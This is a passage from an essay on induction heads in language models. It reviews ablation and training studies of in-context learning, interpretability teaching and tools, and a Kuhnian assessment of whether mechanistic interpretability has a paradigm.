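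Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on ordinary language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, removing the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores cut this benefit by 63.8% on a task that involved telling subjective sentences from objective ones, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. After the same removal of induction heads, the model did worse on a sentiment task with examples than without them. But on hate speech detection, removing induction heads did no more harm than removing random heads.

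This is good evidence that the removed heads matter for few-shot learning, but it has two limits. First, the answer in all these tasks is one of a few labels that already appear in the prompt, so a model can succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label. Second, Crosbie and Shutova chose the heads by a single score and did not check whether those heads had a second function, though they noted that other mechanisms might contribute too.

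### Function-vector heads

A second function was plausible because other researchers had found a different kind of head that helps with few-shot tasks. The outputs of these heads can be used to extract a function vector, which represents the task in a prompt. For example, if researchers extract one from a prompt that pairs words with their opposites and add it to the model's calculations on a prompt with no examples, the model starts to give opposites. Eric Todd and colleagues and, independently, Roee Hendel and colleagues described these vectors in 2023 and 2024.

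Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They used Todd's method to identify function-vector heads:

1. Give the model many intact prompts for one task, each with ten examples, and record a head's average output.
2. Scramble the answers in the prompts, so that "hot" might go with "short" and "tall" with "cold". The examples no longer show what the task is.
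3. Replace the head's output on a scrambled prompt with its average from the intact prompts, and see how much the probability of the right answer rises.

*function-vector score = P(right answer, with the replacement) − P(right answer, without it)*

They averaged this over tasks. A head scores highly if its output alone tells the rest of the model what to do.

Yin and Steinhardt then compared the top 2% of heads by induction score with the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. Function-vector heads were also slightly deeper in the network than induction heads. But the scores were related, since in most models the typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90% to 95% of all heads, and the typical induction head ranked about as highly by function-vector score. Removing many heads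 by induction score will therefore remove some that also carry function vectors.

### Ablation with exclusion

Yin and Steinhardt used 26 tasks to score the heads and 19 others to measure accuracy, so they did not test the heads on the tasks they had used to select them. They removed between 1% and 20% of a model's heads by replacing each head's output with its average.

When they simply removed heads in the order of each ranking, they found, as Crosbie and Shutova had, that removing induction heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads lowered it even more, especially in larger models.

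They then repeated the experiment with what they called exclusion, which meant leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads in place when removing induction heads, and vice versa. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads now hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still hurt it badly. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

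Because the heads that score highly on both measures are protected from removal, the experiment shows what other induction heads contribute but reveals little about why the shared heads matter. They might matter partly because they perform induction. The comparison is also uneven. The function-vector score measures a head's effect on few-shot answers, while the induction score measures only its attention on random tokens, so one would expect the function-vector score to be better at finding the heads that few-shot answers need. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that induction heads do most few-shot learning in large models. If they did, removing up to a fifth of a model's heads in order of induction score should do more harm than removing heads at random, even with a few heads protected.

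By contrast, removing induction heads reduced the token-loss difference more than removing function-vector heads did in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Yin and Steinhardt concluded that much of the apparent conflict with the 2022 paper came from using one name for two abilities. The overlap between the two kinds of head and the small size of the models in earlier work explained some of the rest.

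In Yin and Steinhardt's smallest models, removing either kind of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did, whereas Olsson and colleagues had found large effects in small models. These results are not directly comparable, because Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time with attention frozen, while Yin and Steinhardt removed groups of heads without freezing it.

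### Do function-vector heads begin as induction heads?

Yin and Steinhardt also followed the heads through eight checkpoints of seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction.

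They suggested two explanations. Induction heads may be an early, simpler version of function-vector heads that makes function-vector heads easier to learn. Alternatively, a function-vector head may combine induction with something else, and its induction score falls only because its attention becomes more varied. The first explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. If function-vector heads needed induction, as the second suggests, those with low induction scores should matter little, but removing them lowered accuracy substantially.

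The answer also depends on what counts as induction. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.82 between function-vector heads and "symbolic induction heads", which continue an abstract pattern instead of repeating particular tokens. The study tested the connection in Gemma 2-2B with patterns such as ABA, where the third item repeats the first. Without examples, the model was right 1% of the time. Adding a function vector raised this to 86%, and removing the symbolic induction heads then lowered it only to 65%. For the pattern ABB, removing them made no difference. The vector can therefore largely replace what these heads supply, as one would expect if they normally help produce it. Function-vector heads are distinct from induction heads when induction is defined using random tokens, but may not be when it is defined using abstract patterns.

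*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) reports that in three Pythia models, some function-vector heads write information about the task while others work against it.

### Training a model that gains nothing from copying

Watching heads change cannot show whether the earlier stage was necessary. Yin and Steinhardt suggested suppressing induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads still develop. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using a training method they called HAPAX, after *hapax legomena*, words that occur only once in a text.

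In ordinary training, every token contributes to the loss. HAPAX leaves out any token that induction could have predicted, which is any token at position *j* for which

*xᵢ₋₁ = xⱼ₋₁ and xᵢ = xⱼ*

at some earlier position *i*. Suppose that a text contains "D", "urs", "ley" twice. The model still reads the second copy, but the second "urs" and the second "ley" do not count towards its loss, because "D urs" and "urs ley" have occurred before. The second "D" does count, since nothing before it gives it away.

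Şahin and colleagues trained two models with 1 billion parameters on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX, which masked 31.7% of the tokens. They tested both on random sequences of 25 tokens, each followed by a repeat. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the ordinary model's. To check whether learning from fewer tokens explained the drop, they trained another model with the same number of tokens masked at random. After 5,000 steps, this model copied with 93.5% accuracy, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the HAPAX model.

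The phase change also disappeared. In the ordinary model, 12 of the 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and they did so suddenly. In the HAPAX model, only one head passed 0.8, and the scores rose gradually.

Şahin and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the HAPAX model could still learn tasks from examples. They used 34 "abstractive" tasks, in which the model has to produce an answer instead of finding it in the prompt. A prompt might pair Greece with Athens and China with Beijing, then ask about Egypt. But some tasks have few possible answers, so the right one can appear among the examples by chance. They also tested the models with such examples excluded.

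| Average accuracy on 34 tasks | Ordinary model | HAPAX model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompts | 20.6% | 19.5% |
| Right answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% |

The ordinary model's small lead on standard prompts comes from three tasks that involve whole sentences. It averaged 39.2% on them, but only 4.7% when the researchers kept the right answer out of the examples, so most of its success on these tasks depended on having the answer in the prompt. On the other 31 tasks, the HAPAX model was slightly ahead even with standard prompts, at about 20% against 19%.

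But the second row probably overstates the HAPAX model's ability. HAPAX removes the reward for copying, but it also discourages repetition. A token counts towards the loss only if it has not followed the same preceding token before, so induction always gives the wrong answer at the positions that count. Six of the model's ten highest-scoring heads lowered the logit of the token they should have copied. Avoiding repetition helps when every answer in the prompt is wrong for the question, but hurts when the right answer appears there. Together, the two rows are evidence that the ability survived, but not that suppressing induction improved it.

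Şahin and colleagues also used the two models to test what the token-loss difference measures. It jumped in the ordinary model as usual, but got worse during training in the HAPAX model. When they counted only tokens that induction could not predict, the jump disappeared from the ordinary model, and the two models were statistically indistinguishable. The sudden rise in the 2022 measure therefore seems to come mainly from copying repeated text.

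These results weaken the idea that induction heads are a necessary precursor to function-vector heads. Function-vector heads still formed in the HAPAX model and mattered for abstractive tasks. When the examples did not contain the right answers, the two models began to improve on these tasks at about the same time. If function-vector heads had to develop from strong induction heads, they should have appeared late or not at all in the HAPAX model.

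A weaker version of the idea remains possible, in which function-vector heads might need only a weak form of induction to start forming. HAPAX did not eliminate induction heads. One still had a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and others had lower scores. The researchers suspect that some of this prefix matching comes from the random starting weights. When they gave an untrained model the output of a trained layer that contained previous-token heads, its highest prefix-matching score rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

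HAPAX also leaves most fuzzy matches in place. A stricter version masked tokens with similar embeddings, such as the same word with and without a space before it. This removed 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying by 89%. The stricter model still did better than the ordinary one on 16 of the 26 tasks where they differed significantly with the right answers excluded, but it did worse on 17 of 24 with standard prompts.

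The main comparison uses one random seed at one model size. Two further runs with different seeds and hardware, and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models, showed similar trends. Both models had low accuracy on many tasks, such as 4% to 6% on word translation, so the experiment can't show whether more demanding kinds of in-context learning would also survive.

### More induction does not mean more learning

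If induction heads were the main source of few-shot ability, encouraging them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added short copying exercises to the training text of models with up to 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, half of the ordinary texts came with an exercise, and this share fell steadily to zero. Models of the same size received the same number of training updates.

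The exercises made induction heads appear in earlier layers in the two smaller model sizes. Sabry and Belz describe the increase in induction activity as reliable, but at 1 billion parameters the model trained only on natural text had earlier and stronger induction heads. Few-shot accuracy on standard benchmarks hardly changed at any size. On simple tasks from Todd's work, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best without the exercises.

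They then removed the highest-scoring induction heads in each layer, or the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows the percentage change in average accuracy on the simple tasks.

| Parameters | Natural text: induction heads removed | Natural text: random heads removed | With exercises: induction heads removed | With exercises: random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 billion | −22.6% | +17.0% | −4.9% | +7.3% |
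| 0.5 billion | −14.6% | −4.2% | −10.3% | +3.8% |
| 1 billion | −19.5% | −4.0% | −14.5% | −2.6% |

At every size, removing induction heads hurt the model trained on natural text more than the model trained with the exercises. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises produce redundant induction heads, so the model depends less on any one of them. Removing random heads from the smallest model produced a gain of 17%, which suggests that these measurements are noisy.

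Induction heads mattered here even at 1 billion parameters. This does not necessarily contradict Yin and Steinhardt, because Sabry and Belz did not keep function-vector heads intact, and in some of their tasks the model can copy the answer from the question. The exercises also replaced some natural text, and models trained on them were worse at predicting natural text, which may have cancelled out a benefit.

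How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on how its developers build it. The October 2026 study *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compared three models based on a 3-billion-parameter design, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens. The first was an ordinary transformer with 36 layers. The second grew from four layers to 36 as the researchers repeatedly duplicated some of its layers. The third ran a block of eight layers twice.

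The researchers used Yin and Steinhardt's method, including its exclusion step, and found the same division in all three models. Removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, while the reverse was true for the token-loss difference. Removing enough induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one on both measures. In the grown model, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads that had formed before the first duplication. Duplicating layers had copied the induction heads in them, which may be why the grown model relied on induction heads more.

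The study also measured the damage at each position in texts of 4,096 tokens. The damage from removing function-vector heads mostly levelled off after the early part of a text, while the damage from removing induction heads kept growing. In the grown and looped models, removing induction heads eventually did more damage. The continued growth makes sense if induction heads retrieve particular material, because a longer text contains more to retrieve. The share of in-context learning that induction heads perform therefore varies with position in the text, even within one model.

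### The solved puzzle and the larger promise

Researchers have largely explained the copying part of in-context learning. Şahin and colleagues used the induction algorithm to choose which tokens to mask, and the model's copying collapsed as expected.

The proposal that induction heads account for in-context learning in general was a promise, in Kuhn's sense, that they would help solve a much larger problem. It has held up best where the answer is already in the prompt, as in Crosbie and Shutova's labelling tasks or the artificial sequences Saanum and colleagues used to test Qwen models. When a model has to infer a task and produce a new answer, the evidence favours function-vector heads, at least in models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. Nobody has published comparable ablations for the largest commercial models.

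Even the original measure now offers less support for the hypothesis than it seemed to. If the sudden rise in the token-loss difference comes mostly from repeated text, then showing that induction heads cause it shows little more than that these heads copy repeated text. Olsson and colleagues invited this kind of correction by defining their measure openly and asking others to test the hypothesis.

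Researchers still describe the result differently. In 2026, Pouw and colleagues presented the 2022 hypothesis as a finding that Crosbie and Shutova corroborated. Saldaña Ulloa uses "in-context learning" for a score that measures only copying. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, is more careful and limits the causal claim to attention-only models, for which Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as strong.

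## How researchers use induction heads as a model for other work

Kuhn expected to find a community's exemplars in its textbooks, lectures and laboratory exercises, and in the published solutions that working scientists imitate. Induction heads often appear in teaching material on mechanistic interpretability. It is harder to tell how far researchers imitate the original work, because they have borrowed its attention test much more often than its analysis of weights.

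### Learning the field by finding the heads

ARENA, a training programme for technical AI safety research, requires its students to study induction heads. In version 2.0 of the course, students spent four compulsory days building transformers and learning the basics of mechanistic interpretability, including induction heads, and then had four days of optional work. A later version has two compulsory sets of exercises, which still cover induction heads, and six optional ones, which include the name-tracking circuit from *Interpretability in the Wild* and networks that do modular addition. BlueDot's *Unit 2*, part of another AI safety course, also makes induction heads compulsory and the other two topics optional.

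Jacob Hilton's *Deep Learning Curriculum* includes an exercise on finding the induction heads in GPT-2. *Find the induction heads in GPT-2* describes one learner's attempt, which took about eight hours, most of it spent on ARENA's material. The learner came away with a general idea of how to reverse-engineer a model's behaviour. Kuhn thought physics students learn in much the same way.

Some introductions build up to the induction head. Poncini (2024), in *Transformer mechanistic interpretability*, divided an introductory talk into motivation, transformer architecture, and induction heads. In the online textbook chapter *Induction heads*, readers apply every technique from the earlier chapters to a complete case study. The companion exercises on the Transformer Circuits Thread are more demanding. Readers write attention head weights by hand to carry out an algorithm, so they can't skip a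 step they don't understand.

Other courses start with different topics. A Bau Lab course on "neural mechanics" at Northeastern University opens with the logit lens, a method that turns a model's intermediate vectors into predicted words, and lists *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* only as supplementary reading that week. But an online course from the same lab has a chapter on induction heads directly after one on how transformers work.

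### A detector built into the software

Students and researchers often look for the heads with ready-made software. The documentation for TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.head_detector module*, part of a widely used library for inspecting language models, lists three types of head that the program can find by name: previous-token heads, duplicate-token heads and induction heads. The program compares a head's attention weights *A* with a table *D* that has a 1 wherever an ideal head might attend and a 0 everywhere else:

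*score = Σ DᵢⱼAᵢⱼ / Σ Aᵢⱼ*

The score is the share of the head's attention that goes to the expected positions. Unlike the prefix-matching score, it counts every position in the text. On a text of 50 random tokens followed by the same 50, a perfect induction head would score only about 0.5, because the first 50 positions have nothing to match. Users can exclude attention to the first token, where inactive heads often attend, which brings the score closer to 1. A threshold taken from a paper that used one score may therefore be wrong for the other.

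TransformerLens also offers a stricter score, which subtracts the differences between the predicted and actual attention from 1. If a researcher predicts weights of 0.2 and 0.8 on two tokens and the head gives each 0.5, the differences add up to 0.6 and the score is 0.4. The default score would be 1, because all the attention went to the two predicted tokens. Both scores measure only attention, not what the head writes, whether a previous-token head feeds it, or whether the model depends on it.

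The mlxterp library also has its own induction score, and a tutorial called *Induction heads* teaches the library. HeadVis, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, lets users pick out heads with a different induction score.

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), the Anthropic researchers Olah and Jermyn warned about this way of working. They criticised papers that define a metric, assume that it tracks some property of interest, and then measure it with great care. They compared this to what the physicist Richard Feynman called cargo cult science, which has the outward form of research but not its substance. Their own group had made a similar mistake when summary statistics made a new training method look promising. The researchers discovered the problem only when they inspected the resulting features.

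The induction score is better grounded than the metrics the warning was about, because researchers understood the mechanism in small models before they defined the score. But the warning still applies. When Wang removed the five heads with the highest induction scores from GPT-2 large, copying fell by only 3.6%.

Neel Nanda, who created the library, had worked on both Anthropic papers. By the time he appeared on AXRP (2023), a podcast on AI safety research, he had left Anthropic and was producing resources to help build the field. His involvement in the original work makes the teaching weaker evidence of spontaneous adoption, but it isn't unusual for someone in his position to teach, as Lavoisier did when he wrote a textbook of the new chemistry.

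### New methods tested on a familiar case

Researchers who invent a method need a case where they already know roughly what they should find. Induction heads have often been that case, as they were for causal scrubbing. The clamping experiments in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* were inspired by optogenetics, which neuroscientists use to control chosen nerve cells with light. The researchers adapted the idea to networks in training and developed it using the induction circuit.

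Another example is the local learning coefficient, which comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weights can produce the same function. Suppose that the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within *ε* of the trained model's loss shrinks in proportion to

*ε^λ*

as *ε* gets smaller. The coefficient is *λ*. If *λ* is 1, halving *ε* halves the volume, and if *λ* is 10, it divides the volume by about 1,000. A low coefficient means that the model has much more freedom to vary without getting worse, so in this sense it is simpler.

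According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, the 2026 survey, estimates of the coefficient change during training at about the same time as known events, such as the appearance of specialised attention heads. A refined version of the measure applies to single heads, and its developers tried it on the two-layer transformers with previous-token and induction heads described earlier. All these comparisons are retrospective, and nobody has yet used the coefficient to predict a transition before it happened. Familiar cases have therefore helped researchers to calibrate the measure, but have not shown that it can find anything new.

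Researchers checked sparse autoencoders in a similar way. When they trained the autoencoders on the outputs of attention heads, they found families of features, some of which matched the behaviour already attributed to induction heads. The new method also changed how people describe that behaviour. The survey team concludes that induction is easier to understand as the product of many interacting features than of isolated heads.

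The smeared-key experiment may have had a more practical successor in gradient routing, where developers decide which weights can learn from examples of a chosen concept. The ability then forms in a known part of the network, and developers can later switch it off. *Understanding AI from the Inside* identifies smeared keys as the antecedent because that experiment showed that a change in architecture can control whether and when a mechanism forms. If the link is real, it would be a good example of applying a solution to a different kind of problem. However, reviewers noticed the resemblance afterwards, and that doesn't establish that the inventors of gradient routing had induction heads in mind.

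Research on automated circuit discovery relies more on the name-tracking task from *Interpretability in the Wild* than on induction heads. The survey uses that paper's prompts as its standard example of a dataset for such work. One program, ACDC, deletes connections one by one and keeps each deletion if the model still shows the behaviour. Faster methods estimate the effect of many deletions at once.

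Using induction heads as a test case is also different from using them as an exemplar, because an exemplar should affect what researchers look for next. Geneticists test techniques on fruit flies because they know the animal well, but this doesn't commit them to explaining other animals by analogy with flies.

Trott gives the clearest example of using induction heads as a model for other work. He asked why induction heads had been relatively successful as a generalisable finding and drew criteria from the answer. Their function is defined in terms of sequences of tokens, the units a language model handles, rather than human concepts. It also has an obvious connection to next-token prediction, which training rewards. Finally, exact matching might extend to more abstract matching, which would connect a small mechanism to the behaviour of the whole model. Trott then chose previous-token heads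 for his own study, partly because they also deal directly with tokens and help with prediction. This was a cautious choice, since previous-token heads are already half of the induction circuit.

### What later explanations have to show

To make the case for induction heads, researchers read the algorithm from the weights of small models, removed heads to see what the models could no longer do, and tracked the heads' formation during training. Later researchers seldom do all three.

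*Interpretability in the Wild* set requirements of a different kind, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe as the usual criteria for circuits. Let *F(C)* be how well a circuit *C* performs the task by itself and *F(M)* how well the whole model *M* does. The circuit is faithful if the two are close. It is complete if

*|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|*

is small for every set of parts *K* that one could remove from the circuit. It is minimal if, for every part *v*, there is some set *K* of the other parts for which

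*|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|*

is large.

Redundant induction heads show why the extra sets are necessary. Suppose either of two heads can do all the copying. A circuit that includes only one of them seems faithful, because it copies as well as the model does. But if we remove that head from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still copies using the other head, so the circuit is incomplete. If a circuit includes both heads, removing one changes nothing, so that head looks superfluous until we remove the other as well.

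Elhage and colleagues did not apply tests like these in 2021, so the later standard for completeness is higher. Researchers often can't fully meet it, because satisfying one of the three criteria can make the others harder to satisfy, and checking every set of parts takes too long. According to the 2026 survey, a circuit typically explains 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour.

The same survey proposes five dimensions for judging explanations: whether they attribute the behaviour to the right components, how much of the behaviour they cover, how stable they are across seeds and checkpoints, whether the components are causally necessary and sufficient, and whether people can understand and use the result. For methods that reconstruct a model's activations, one measure of coverage has the same form as the score that Redwood Research used to test the standard description of induction.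 The stability tests partly correspond to tracking how induction heads form. The five dimensions don't include reading the algorithm from the weights, which Olsson and colleagues cared about most.

Some researchers still want weights they can read, and train special models to get them. Leo Gao and colleagues trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero, so that each part has few connections to trace. They found small circuits for particular tasks and confirmed with mean ablation that these were necessary and sufficient. Such models take much more compute to train than ordinary models of similar ability, and the method is hard to extend beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

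Other critics would set a standard that induction heads don't meet. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) first use induction heads to illustrate a mechanistic explanation, meaning one that identifies causes inside the network. They then describe a narrower definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. To satisfy it, researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises a text as a repeating pattern and how it turns the head's attention into a prediction. They acknowledge that few people have adopted this definition, which would exclude most early work in the field.

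At the other extreme, an anonymous web page titled *Case Study* calls the induction head arguably "the strongest mechanistic claim" in the field. It grades the claim against 27 criteria adapted from philosophy of science, neuroscience, pharmacology, measurement theory and interpretability, and rates it "triangulated", meaning that independent kinds of evidence agree. This comes closest to using the induction head as a standard for judging other explanations, but the result the page grades is tidier than what researchers have found.

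### How retellings simplify the result

According to *Case Study*, the mechanism needs exactly two components, has no redundancy, and is the only circuit whose full causal chain researchers have verified. The page leaves out causal scrubbing results showing that several first-layer heads contribute even in a two-layer model. Further down, it contradicts its claim of no redundancy by mentioning redundant induction heads in larger models. It also reverses the history, saying that researchers discovered the mechanism from in-context learning curves and then confirmed it in the weights. They actually described it from the weights in 2021 and published the curves in 2022.

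Tutorials tend instead to exaggerate how much induction heads explain. The mlxterp tutorial *Induction heads* presents them, without qualification, as the mechanism behind in-context and few-shot learning. The textbook chapter *Induction heads* explains how models learn from examples in a prompt by stating that "the answer is induction heads". Its example is the text "The cat chased the mouse. The dog chased the", which the model is supposed to continue with "bone". But literal induction would predict "mouse", which followed "chased the" earlier. "Bone" does not appear in the text, so a head would need some further knowledge about dogs to promote it.

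Experts also simplify the induction circuit. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe induction heads as searching for an earlier "A" while other heads attend to the token after it, but in the standard circuit the induction head itself attends to the token after "A". On the Transformer Circuits Thread, Olsson and colleagues described the 2021 work as giving "a near-complete account" of small attention-only models, which was generous given what Redwood Research later found.

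Olsson and colleagues studied models with up to 13 billion parameters and restricted only their ablations to small ones. Some later papers understate this work by saying that it covered only small models. The error matters when someone presents an experiment on a larger model as the first look at induction heads at that size, although it may well be the first causal test.

Kuhn thought that science textbooks routinely mention only the parts of older work that look like contributions to present problems, so past scientists seem to have been working on today's questions. His example was Newton, who credited Galileo with showing that the constant force of gravity produces a motion proportional to the square of the time. Galileo had described the motion but rarely mentioned forces, so Newton was crediting him with answering a question that was really Newton's own.

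Tutorials have simplified the history of induction heads, much as Kuhn said textbooks simplify a field's history after a revolution. Olsson and colleagues measured the difference in loss between earlier and later tokens, but tutorials now credit them with explaining few-shot learning, a question that other researchers took up later. The comparison is limited because no revolution separates the tutorials from the original papers, which a student can read in an afternoon. The simplification shows that teachers treat the result as settled, but teachers in any field treat popular results this way.

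### Rival examples

Induction heads are not the only solved problem that researchers could take as a model. The table compares them with four others.

| Case | Questions it raised | What later researchers reuse | Place in ARENA's transformer course |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | When and why the heads form; how much in-context learning they do | The attention score; the heads as parts of larger circuits | Compulsory |
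| Curve detectors | Whether similar circuits form in other networks | Several kinds of evidence for one claim, including handmade weights | Not listed |
| Name-tracking circuit | Whether a circuit persists through training and in larger models | The prompts, and the criteria of faithfulness, completeness and minimality | Optional |
| Modular addition | Why a network generalises long after it has memorised its training data | Measures of hidden progress during training | Optional |
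| Sparse features and attribution graphs | Which set of features is the right one | Features as the parts of circuits in large models | Optional, for sparse features |

Curve detectors came first and had very thorough support, but they belong to image networks, and the field has mostly moved to language.

Modular addition is the strongest rival to induction heads as a solved puzzle. Small networks that learn to add numbers on a clock face first memorise the examples and only much later get new sums right, a pattern researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm, which uses trigonometric identities. They used it to define measures showing that the circuit had been growing steadily while the test results stayed poor. Other researchers explained the delay as a competition between memorising and generalising circuits, and from this predicted two new effects that experiments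 confirmed. In one, "ungrokking", a network that has learned to generalise loses the ability when it continues training on too little data.

Modular addition is limited by its artificial setting and by some doubt about whether its explanation is unique. The survey team warns that the quantitative findings have not carried over to the training of large language models. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point to two published explanations of one network trained on an algorithmic task of this kind, which both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

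The name-tracking circuit has probably done more than induction heads to set standards for judging circuits, but it also contains induction heads. *Some common confusion about induction heads* explains that the output of these heads reaches the name mover heads through an intermediate group, so several heads that pass the induction test can together do something more complicated than induction. Here researchers used an earlier solution as a component of a new one, which we would expect of an exemplar on Kuhn's account.

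Sparse features now attract the most interest. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that work from Anthropic often becomes a focus for the whole field, citing the many papers that followed its 2023 results on sparse autoencoders. Attribution graphs build on this work. Researchers replace a model's MLPs with an approximation made of sparse features, then calculate how strongly each active feature influences the others on a single prompt. This lets them study circuits in large models, although the graphs can be enormous and describe an approximation of the model.

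Attribution graphs also explain attention less well than the older work does. Circuit Tracer, the best-known method for building them, holds the attention patterns fixed to keep the calculation simple, so a graph can show what information an attention head moved but not why the head attended where it did. When Kamath and colleagues tried to explain the attention itself, they went back to separating the QK and OV circuits, and their first example was induction.

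### Whether the field thinks it has a paradigm

Most people who have written on the question say that mechanistic interpretability doesn't yet have a paradigm. Olah and Jermyn wrote in 2024 that even its most basic abstractions, such as describing a model in terms of features, were up for debate, and they recommended Kuhn's account of the rival electricians as further reading. They argued that striking patterns can be convincing without statistics if they are too complex to be noise, as when Robert Hooke saw cells through a microscope. Their example from circuits was the pattern of weights between curve detectors. Olah had also worked on induction heads, so the choice is interesting, but an essay about visual patterns would naturally favour curve detectors.

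In the same year, a researcher on the forum LessWrong rated several candidate paradigms, which did not include induction heads, out of five for evidence, generality and openness to further work. The mathematical framework of Elhage and colleagues scored highest, with 4.5, 5 and 5. The superposition hypothesis, that networks store more features than they have dimensions, got 3, 4 and 5. The hypothesis that networks represent features as directions got 2 for both generality and openness.

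This omission matters less than it might seem, because the ratings concern paradigms in Kuhn's wide sense. A single circuit would score lower on generality, as would Galileo's inclined plane. The mathematical framework resembles *f = ma*, and the induction head is the standard example students use to learn how to apply it. The researcher's main complaint was that the framework was too low-level, like trying to answer questions about biology with chemistry. That also fits this picture, since people would need worked examples to connect the framework to what models do.

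In 2025, Trott still considered the field arguably "pre-paradigmatic". Ayonrinde and Jaburi were more hopeful and thought it had begun to "congeal", with survey papers, a workshop at a major conference, and principles, problems and methods that many members share. But they doubted that circuits were unifying the field. They rated circuit research as poor on scope and fruitfulness, two of Kuhn's criteria for choosing between theories, because researchers mostly study circuits one at a time and have few laws for predicting which circuits a network will contain.

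Induction heads are their main exception, since models seem to reuse them for many tasks. They express the value of such reuse as co-explanation, the amount by which an explanation predicts several observations together better than it predicts them separately:

*co-explanation = ln [P(x₁, x₂) / (P(x₁) P(x₂))]*

Each probability assumes that the explanation is true. Suppose a model uses the same induction heads to repeat phrases and to detect repeated names. Before removing these heads, we might expect a 50% chance that performance drops on each task, since other heads may compensate, but expect it to drop on both or neither. The probability that it drops on both is then 0.5, and the co-explanation is ln(0.5/(0.5 × 0.5)), or about 0.69. If separate heads did the two tasks and failed independently, the co-explanation would be zero.

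### A divided community

Kuhn advised finding the group before looking for its paradigm, and mechanistic interpretability has at least two groups. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace one to natural language processing, where researchers had studied attention heads, neurons and internal representations since about 2016 and had held a popular workshop since 2018. The other formed around Olah's work and the AI safety movement, and until mid-2023 it published mostly on blogs, forums and chat servers. Members of the older group complained that the newcomers kept reinventing their methods.

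The groups tell the subject's history differently. Popular guides from the newer community often begin their reading lists in 2021 or 2022, when the induction-head papers appeared, so their readers see these papers as close to the beginning of the field. Saphra and Wiegreffe think the newer community's work largely continues the older one's. But they credit the induction-head work with a step forward, from describing single attention heads to explaining how pairs interact, and they say it excited people in both groups. They also think the groups are converging, partly because the label "mechanistic interpretability" now attracts students and funding.

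### What philosophers have added

Philosophers have recently begun to examine what the field counts as an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish an explanation that reproduces a model's outputs from one that also matches its internal steps. For example, a researcher studying induction who mistook pointer arithmetic for K-composition would have an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs but gets its internal steps wrong.

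Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a network has one correct division into parts. Sparse autoencoders can split a single feature into several finer ones when researchers change the settings, and many people treat this as a problem. Williams and colleagues reply that it is a problem only for those who assume there is one true set of features. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without asking which is the real level. In Kuhn's terms, assuming one true set turns feature splitting into an anomaly.

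On this view, researchers can use both induction heads and induction features, depending on their goal. Heads may be more useful for switching off copying, while explaining why a head matched "gleam" with "dream" requires features.

Williams and colleagues also object to contrasting mechanisms with behaviour. They want researchers to look for behavioural signatures of particular algorithms, including patterns of failure. The induction-head work already contains a good example, in which models became worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" earlier.

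Hardly anyone explicitly calls the induction head an exemplar or a paradigm. The closest statement is in personal notes titled *Induction heads*. Their writer values the circuit because each step has an identifiable component, which makes it "a model for what a mechanistic account of a harder behavior would ...". The writer also says that the circuit doesn't explain how a model infers a format from a few examples or follows an instruction.
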